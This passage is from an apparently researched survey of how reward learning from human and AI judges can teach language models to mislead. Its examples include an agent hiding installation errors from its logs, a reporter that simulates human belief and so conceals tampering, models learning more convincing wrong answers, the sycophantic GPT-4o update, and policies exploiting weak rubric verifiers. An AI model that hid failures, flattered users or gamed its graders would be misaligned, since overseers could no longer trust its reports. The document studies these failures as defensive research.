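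A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Its *underestimation error* is the same thing in the other direction. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value. It looks better partly because it hides faults.
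- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value. It sacrifices real value to display its effort or its good conduct.

They prove that if events fully determine the log, and RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one, the preferred policy shows at least one of these failures.

Their example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points and failing to install it subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages, and a failure hidden in this way costs one extra point. Suppose the installation works half the time. The true values are

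Log errors openly: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5

Hide errors: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0

When the agent hides a failure, the log mentions only the drivers. The evaluator can't tell whether the agent failed and hid it, for a total of −5, or never tried to install CUDA, for a total of 1. An evaluator who considers these equally likely values the silent log at −2. Hiding errors then looks worth

0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5

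When the honest policy logs a failure openly, the judge sees how bad it is. The judge therefore still rates that policy at 3.5, and RLHF selects the policy that hides errors because the judge rates it higher.

A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. If the evaluator puts the probability that a silent log conceals a failure above 5/6, it rates the silent log below an admitted failure, and the agent does better by being honest. But suspicion can also lead to overjustification, where the agent chooses a worse action to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. However, stopping leaves the same silent log, which the evaluator values at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. Attempting CUDA openly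 is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

Training can account for what the evaluator doesn't see. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the evaluator's exact beliefs found it in three. In real use, developers would have to estimate what each evaluator infers from each log. Even knowing this exactly may not be enough. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback on logs can show how people would value those two cases separately.

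Lang and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the policy behaves. How suspicious the evaluator should be therefore depends on the policy, which keeps changing during training.

### Reporting what is true or what people would believe

An obvious remedy is to ask the model about whatever the judge can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why it is hard to train a model to answer such questions honestly.

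*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But if the predictor correctly predicts the video after such tampering, its computation presumably represents the tampering somewhere. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a component that uses this computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

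Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts the prediction model's inferences into terms people understand. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. After undetectable tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

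The developers can confidently label only scenes in which people can tell what happened. In those scenes, what people believe is true, so the direct translator and the human simulator both give the labelled answers, and training has no basis for favouring either. If some labels are wrong, training favours the simulator. For example, if people label 10,000 scenes and get 50 wrong, the simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels, while the translator disagrees with the 50 wrong ones.

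Better labels only partly solve this problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person tamper with the vault in a way that would fool other people, and then label the result. This defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a very thorough observer who checks for every trick a person could have thought of. AI assistants could teach people about more tricks, but then the reporter could simulate a person with that help. It would still fail to report tampering that relies on physics neither the people nor their assistants understand.

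This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject any training method for which they can describe a plausible failure, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find when both fit the data. Some early evidence is hopeful. Researchers at OpenAI compared the flaws a model could detect in its own answers with those it mentioned when asked for a critique. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike calls the gap surprisingly small and asks why, if the problem is large, it is so hard to demonstrate in existing models. He also finds it worrying that the gap didn't shrink as models grew.

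### Is checking easier than producing?

In the same essay, Leike makes the best-known case against pessimism about judges. He argues that in many fields evaluating an answer is easier than producing it, so a judge doesn't need to know as much as the policy. Computer scientists believe that for a large class of problems, finding a solution is much harder than verifying one. Spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build.

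His most relevant example is academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, and reviewing it takes about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77 percent of the decisions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 percent. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, as the students' verdicts in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed.

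The principle that checking work is easier than producing it has clear exceptions, and *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* itself gives some of them. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in them, and the market is full of poor products.

A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a proposal to have AI systems do alignment research, objects more broadly that selecting for research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects for research that fools the reviewer. The commenter concludes that evaluation stops being easier than generation "when Goodhart is the main problem". This goes too far for mathematics, where a proof checker stays reliable however hard the policy searches. But the commenter is right that comparing effort is not enough, since a judge can find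 checking answers far easier than producing them and still approve mostly wrong ones.

Suppose a policy solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the judge accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. In 10,000 attempts, the judge accepts about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in eleven is right. Training then raises the probability of the accepted answers, most of which are wrong. Harder problems therefore need a more accurate judge, even if the policy has not learned to make wrong answers convincing.

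Leike concedes much of this. He warns that answers designed to deceive may be far harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a hidden flaw in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will overlook the flaw. He also doubts that checking code is easier than writing it when running the code would be dangerous.

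So the disagreement is mainly about fields between mathematics and pure opinion, and of these, the participants have the most at stake in alignment research. In 2023 Leike argued that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike (2026) wrote on X that most of it is "not very crisp" and takes "research taste" to evaluate. This is compatible with his earlier claim but makes the judge's task sound harder. Redwood Research thinks checking may not be much easier than producing when the work is conceptually confusing and experts often disagree.

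### A judge that improves along with the policy

People's judgment may stay the same while AI improves, but AI can help them judge. A person who would never find a subtle bug in a large program can often confirm it after a model points to the line and supplies an input that triggers it. In an OpenAI experiment, critiques written by a model helped people find 50 percent more flaws in summaries.

Leike's 2023 talk extends this into a series of levels. People train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, then use it to judge harder tasks, and train a better assistant on those. Knowing when to trust the assistant is hard, because at higher levels it does work that people can't evaluate directly. Leike worries that a model might learn to recognize which tasks are too hard for its evaluators to check, and stop acting as intended on those tasks.

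A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that current models are already "pretty smart and very aligned" and can monitor the next generation. Redwood Research disputes the premise and reports that misleading write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers even when the reviewers had been told what kind of cheating to look for. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, adding a critic helped a weaker AI judge in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

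How fast would a judge need to improve? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which

probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent therefore wins about one game in eleven. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent in each game. The researchers plotted these ratings against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The last column below gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

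| Game | What the overseer must do | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that a model has inserted into a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
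| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseers improve, opponents barely change | 9.4% |

Debate's figure looks much better than the others partly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

The slopes matter more for the question of whether a judge can keep up. If an overseer has general rating g, the opponent has g + Δ, and both lie on the fitted straight lines, then

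overseer's rating − opponent's rating = c + (m₁ − m₂)·g − m₂·Δ

where these are their ratings in the game, c is a constant, and m₁ and m₂ are the slopes for overseers and opponents. If both become more capable and the gap Δ stays the same, oversight gets easier when m₁ is larger than m₂. That was the case in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code the opposite held, so an overseer that merely kept pace would lose ground. The reason was fairly mundane: more capable opponents more often produced a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

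The success rates are reported with decimals, but they are much less certain than that precision implies. They come from the fitted lines and assume the best possible chain of intermediate overseers, in which each model oversees a somewhat stronger one that then oversees the next. Every link must succeed, and the researchers tested only single links. The 10 percent for Backdoor Code is also hard to reconcile with the games themselves, where even the strongest opponents did little better than 50 percent against the weakest overseers. Chatbot Arena scores are a doubtful measure of general ability here, since they record which answers people like.

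Engels and colleagues instructed the opponents to deceive. In ordinary RLHF nobody gives that instruction, so any tendency to mislead has to come from the reward.

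## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead people?

Wen and colleagues looked for such a tendency in what they meant to be an ordinary RLHF set-up. They chose two tasks with known answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was right. One was the programming task from the first section, in which the policy earned reward when its programs passed two simple tests. The problems came from the APPS collection, and ten students judged the programs.

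The other task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The policy chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but reading all of it would have taken about 15 minutes. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

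For QuALITY, the researchers trained the policy against two reward models. The task-specific one imitated people's verdicts on arguments from an earlier experiment, and the general one imitated votes from Chatbot Arena. The policies in both tasks had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than current models. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the policy had produced them before or after training.

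| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings, so the extra approval did not reflect better answers. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than if they had guessed at random.

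Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't try less hard either. The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setting, though the programming result, from only ten students, barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

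The evaluators' comments give some idea of what changed. Before training, the policy often invented irrelevant evidence and sometimes argued for both answers. Afterwards, it invented authoritative-sounding statistics and argued consistently for one side. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full tests. The original policy's attempt passed 58.3 percent of the full tests, and its clear organization made its mistake easy to find.

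As a check, the researchers also trained policies with correctness itself as the reward. Accuracy rose, and false acceptance increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the more convincing mistakes.

They also tried to detect wrong programs from the policy's internal activity, using a small classifier called a *probe*. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared, and their probe for that model scored 99.3 percent, meaning it almost always rated a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one. On the RLHF-trained policy, a similar probe did no better than chance, which is 50 percent. Perhaps the policy didn't represent its programs as flawed, in which case there was no deception to detect. Either way, a probe's success on deliberately trained deception is a poor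 guide to whether it will catch misleading answers that training produces by accident.

### A judge that never saw the story

Wen and colleagues published these results at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the same conference's blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) questioned how realistic the experiment was. They had planned to build on its code. They reproduced the QuALITY training result, without the human study, but noticed that their trained policies chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

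The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the questions, and it rated about 86 to 88 percent of cases as insufficient. A policy that answered perfectly when the passage was sufficient and guessed otherwise would be right only about 57 percent of the time.

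The reward model scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. It didn't receive the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether the story supported it.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup that used the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the policy give its reasoning before its answer. This time, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent along with the proxy reward, and the reward hacking disappeared.

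In one run, Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened passages and the uninformed reward model but kept the newer policy model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it didn't fall as the proxy reward rose. The missing story therefore explains why the policy learned so little about the task, but it can't fully explain why accuracy fell in the original set-up. They also counted only a fall in accuracy as reward hacking. A policy whose accuracy stayed near chance could still have been learning to argue more convincingly, and only a study with human evaluators would have detected that.

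Wen and colleagues answered that both limits were realistic. People with little time can't check every answer against a long document, and many developers shorten texts because they lack the computing power to process them whole. The first author also pointed to earlier experiments in which human judges could not read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other sources of information and that the published paper mentions neither limit.

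The defence is more convincing for the judge than for the policy. Hurried reviewers do approve work without reading the sources. But a policy that can't find the right answer can't learn to give it, so the experiment can't show whether the policy would have learned to be right or only to sound right if it could have done either.

The critics' evidence is also narrow. They repaired one of three settings and recruited no human evaluators. Each training run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had the resources for only one run at a time. They found a milder version of the same flaw in the programming task, where 30 to 35 percent of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit, but they didn't repeat the training there.

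Both sides agree that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how large the effect is and whether it would appear in realistic training. The QuALITY experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a judge without the evidence to check an answer rewards plausible arguments, and that a policy trained on its verdicts can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

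### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid annotators from users, and note that training on users' approval has already caused this kind of problem in commercial products. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, though many reserve the term for agreeing with users who are wrong. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete.

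OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter account from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

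Several checks missed the problem. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

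The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on much the same signal as training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests. A model trained to earn those ratings should do well on them whether its answers have improved or only become more agreeable. The testers' unease was more informative than its vagueness suggested because it didn't come from the reward signal.

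OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no comparison of versions trained with and without the new reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more controlled test, in which chatbot users were randomly given one of three versions. Each version was trained with a different weight on a prediction of whether users would react with "Love", and each handled at least a million prompts. More weight brought more Love reactions, but the version with the most weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily. The test is evidence that training on users' approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but not that it makes answers less accurate, because the reward mostly changed the model's personality.

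### How a preference for agreement grows

A modest bias in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when training makes a policy more likely to agree with a user's false belief. As in the second section, training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the proxy reward and β the price of moving. Suppose, for simplicity, that every answer agreeing with the false belief scores g points more than every answer correcting it. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

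e^(g/β)

If the policy agrees 30 percent of the time at the start, a gap of 0.5 points with β = 0.5 raises this to 54 percent, and halving β to 0.25 raises it to 76 percent. But if the policy starts out agreeing in only 1 of 1,000 answers, even the smaller β raises agreement to only 0.7 percent. A policy that already gives the correct answer a high probability is therefore much less at risk.

The gap comes from the comparisons that people make between agreeing and correcting answers. Let P be the probability that a reviewer prefers the agreeing answer in such a pair. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the preferences exactly, the average gap in reward equals the average of

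ln(P / (1 − P))

Even when most reviewers prefer agreement to correction in most pairs, the average log-odds of preferring agreement can be negative. Suppose 60 percent of reviewers prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent do in the tenth, where agreeing would be plainly dangerous. The average is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues compared how public reward models score agreement and correction, using factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Best-of-n sampling then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so the same reward model can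 make a policy more or less truthful depending on the question.

Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the policy agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing, but they did not test it in training. In the simple example, this penalty equals the gap of 0.5 points. Applying it would require knowing when the user is wrong, and on hard questions the judge often doesn't know.

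They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question judges the answers, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, because that person may share the mistake.

People's preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. An AI grader rated how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer endorsed the claim more strongly than its rival, minus the share in which it did so less strongly. The last column covers only moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid.

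| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Many of the users' claims were valid, so part of the preference for agreement was a preference for correct answers. On the invalid claims, the large gap in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture about people judging answers to their own questions, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. The negative figure for Community Alignment suggests that developers can reduce the bias through their choice of judges and instructions. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model the general lesson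 that agreement earns reward.

Training a model to be warm can have a similar effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to give warmer responses. The models' error rates on consequential tasks, including medical advice, rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. They also endorsed users' false beliefs more often, especially when users expressed sadness. Performance on standard tests held up, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the change. The models were trained for warmth, not approval, so the result applies to RLHF only to the extent that people reward warm answers.

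### Approval and accuracy after training

Two larger human studies compare people's reactions with some measure of accuracy, though neither repeats Wen and colleagues' design. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could change 76,977 participants' views on 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. They found that further training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and prompting by as much as 27 percent.

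The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers took part in the study, reports that methods that made models more persuasive, including reward models for persuasion, systematically made them less accurate. The institute suggests that the persuasive models put more information into their answers and, when they ran out of reliable facts, added weaker ones. The finding doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. It is also only indirect evidence about RLHF, because some of the models were trained specifically to persuade.

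*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used human approval as the target. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people compared the assistants' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each agent then had three days to improve its assistant, using 213 to 276 of these comparisons and any other legitimate data. People then did a second round of comparisons.

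Eight of the ten assistants gained in human ratings relative to a fixed reference model, after adjustment for length and formatting. The median gain across all ten was 28 points, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of votes. Scores on capability tests barely changed, with the median assistant closing only 2 percentage points more of the gap between the base model and the reference. Changes in ratings and test scores showed no clear relationship (correlation −0.19), but a sample of ten could easily miss a moderate one.

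In the first round, the longer answer won 72 percent of the votes that had a winner. The median answer length of the assistant whose ratings improved most rose from 61 tokens to 508. This isn't necessarily reward hacking, since 61 tokens is often too short to be useful. Another assistant gained 98 points with almost no change in length.

The capability tests used different questions from the ones people asked, and Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the answers that won votes were correct. Their results show that approval can rise with little gain in measured ability, but not whether people also accepted more wrong answers.

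## What happens when an AI model or a rubric does the judging?

Votes from people are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an AI model as the judge instead. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes two recent cases. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 replaced ordinary reward models with a grader that follows written criteria, and the model being trained acts as that grader. For Kimi K3, a judge writes the criteria and then ranks the candidate answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

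Researchers call such a list of criteria a *rubric*. It replaces the question of whether an answer is good with several narrower yes-or-no questions. Developers can read the list and correct it, which they can't do with the parameters of a reward model. But the score is still a proxy, and training can exploit it.

### From a checklist to a score

A verifier, usually a language model, reads the answer and marks each rubric item as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0). Each item has a weight w, which is positive for things a good answer should contain and negative for things it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

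R = (Σ w·g over desired items + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over undesired items) / Σ |w| over all items

The table applies an invented three-item rubric to the earlier question about diet and heart attacks. Answer A was the confident yes with three citations, and answer B correctly described the weak evidence. The last column is answer A with caveats added at the end.

| Rubric item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | A plus caveats |
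| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States that no trial counted heart attacks | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Advises people on blood-sugar drugs to see a doctor first | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Claims that trials have shown the diet prevents heart attacks | −4 | yes | no | yes |
| Reward | | 0/12 = 0 | 12/12 = 1 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

The padded answer contradicts itself and still scores two thirds of the maximum. If the developers had left out the third item, the padded answer would have tied with B.

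That would be a fault in the rubric, and no verifier could correct it by applying the rubric more carefully. The verifier can also be at fault. Suppose an answer says only that "the evidence has some limitations", and the verifier counts this as stating that no trial counted heart attacks. A better verifier with the same rubric would have refused the credit.

### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

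Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed an experiment to measure the two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they did two runs that differed only in the verifier. One used GPT-4o-mini, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run.

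The researchers then had three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the policy's answers with the same rubrics. This panel's grades didn't affect training. If the verifier's score rose and the panel's didn't, the rubrics couldn't explain the difference, because the verifier and the panel used the same ones.

To find out what training was reinforcing, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and took the rubric items that the verifier credited only at the later one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. For example, if the policy gains ten credits of equal weight and all three judges reject the same four, the rate is 40 percent.

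| | Medicine, weak verifier | Medicine, strong verifier | Science, weak verifier | Science, strong verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Items wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% → 65% | 15–21% | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong verifier, both rewards rose together, and the exploitation rate showed no upward trend, though it never came close to zero.

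The weak medical verifier looked tolerable before training, when it wrongly credited about one item in ten. By the end of training, the panel rejected about two thirds of the items the verifier had newly credited. The first figure is a share of all items and the second is a share of only the newly credited ones, but training reinforces those new credits.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the verifier more often, because mistakes make up a larger share of new credits when real improvements run out. HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, provides better evidence of harm. The policy trained against the weak verifier peaked there at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained against the strong verifier kept improving and ended at 0.316.

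The exploitation didn't require a policy that knew more than its judge. A model with 7 billion parameters did it, and policies with 14 and 32 billion showed almost the same pattern on the medical questions, starting near 39 percent and rising by about 25 points.

### What the verifiers got wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each, and Mahmoud and colleagues grouped the explanations into three kinds of error:

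- Partial credit for a compound item (36.0 percent). The item requires the answer to name a risk and explain how to reduce it, and the answer only names it.
- Treating something implied as stated (34.6 percent). The item requires a warning about low blood sugar, and the verifier infers one from the advice to see a doctor.
- Matching too loosely (29.4 percent). The item requires the result of a particular trial, and the answer discusses the same topic without giving the result.

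The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy produced more and more answers that nearly met a rubric item, and the verifiers too often counted them as meeting it. The steady mix of errors suggests that the policy didn't discover an unusual exploit. Developers could reduce some of these errors by splitting compound items into separate ones, though the experiment didn't test that.

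### When the rubric leaves out what matters

To test for the other fault, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8 percent of the medical questions, even in the run with the strong verifier. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4 percent.

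They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The ratings changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics give a plausible explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 items and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Another 8.6 percent depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. During training, the share of "contains something" items that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its score on the others fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Its answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

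This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer could mislead. HealthBench's rubrics have the same tendency, with 76.1 percent of the weight on things to include. Its rising score in the strong-verifier run therefore doesn't establish that the answers improved.

The judges without rubrics could also be wrong, since they are AI models and no physicians compared the answers in this part of the study. But ordinary judge bias probably doesn't explain their verdict, because AI judges usually favour longer answers and these preferred the shorter ones. A stronger verifier reduced the loss of quality. In a comparison covering all four runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak medical verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one.

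The link between the rubrics' imbalance and the decline is only a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once and didn't try the obvious test of retraining with more weight on errors.

### Comparing the policy with itself

Running three of the strongest available models on every rubric item is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning sign, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge.

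The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable each answer is for the same policy with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The log-probabilities are averaged per token, so long answers don't dominate. If the average is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.9, the gap shrinks to −0.1, and the policy now writes without seeing the rubric much as it would with it.

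The gap correlated strongly with the panel's reward in all four runs (0.91 to 0.97). Two quantities that both rise and then flatten will correlate strongly regardless, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel reward's peak. The verifier's reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so a developer watching only that reward would have had no reason to stop training.

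The gap probably works because a policy trying to follow the rubric doesn't write the near misses that fool the verifier. For the same reason, the gap can't be used to find what the rubric leaves out. In the strong-verifier runs, it kept improving to the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy. The gap would also make a bad reward, because a policy could bring it to zero by ignoring rubrics altogether.

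### When the policy grades itself

Some training methods compute the reward from the policy's own output, so they don't need a judge or an answer key. With a *majority-vote reward*, the policy answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a point. With a *self-confidence reward*, an answer gets a higher reward when the policy assigns it a higher probability.

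Both can improve accuracy if wrong answers are scattered and right answers coincide. Suppose that on 70 of 100 questions, the policy gives the right answer in 60 percent of its attempts. On the other 30, it gives one particular wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right one 20 percent of the time. Here is how three versions of the policy would do:

| Policy | Agreement with its own most common answer | Accuracy |
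| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 60% | 48% |
| Always gives what was its most common answer | 100% | 70% |
| Answers "0" to every question | 100% | about 0% |

Training first raises accuracy from 48 to 70 percent, though on the 30 harder questions accuracy falls from 20 percent to zero. After that, the reward can't distinguish a policy that is right 70 percent of the time from one that is almost never right. Training can easily produce the useless policy, because when the policy's attempts at a question give many different answers, a stock answer needs only a few votes to win, and training then makes it more common. Because the same parameters produce every answer, the stock answer can spread to questions that the policy used to get right.

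Taking the votes only once, from the starting policy, would prevent this collapse, because answering "0" to every question would no longer match the votes. But accuracy could then rise above 70 percent only through luck or generalization from other questions.

Self-confidence has a similar effect. With the KL penalty from earlier sections, and the logarithm of an answer's starting probability p as the reward, training makes the new probability proportional to

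p^(1 + 1/β)

The formula does not depend on whether an answer is right. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 50 percent, against rivals at 30 and 20 percent, rises to 66 percent. Repeating the step from the new policy raises it to 87 percent.

Both methods are weakest on hard questions. Agnihotri and Kapoor had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, attempt 5,584 competition math problems eight times each. On 823 of them it never found the right answer, so any vote among the eight attempts would have rewarded a wrong answer.

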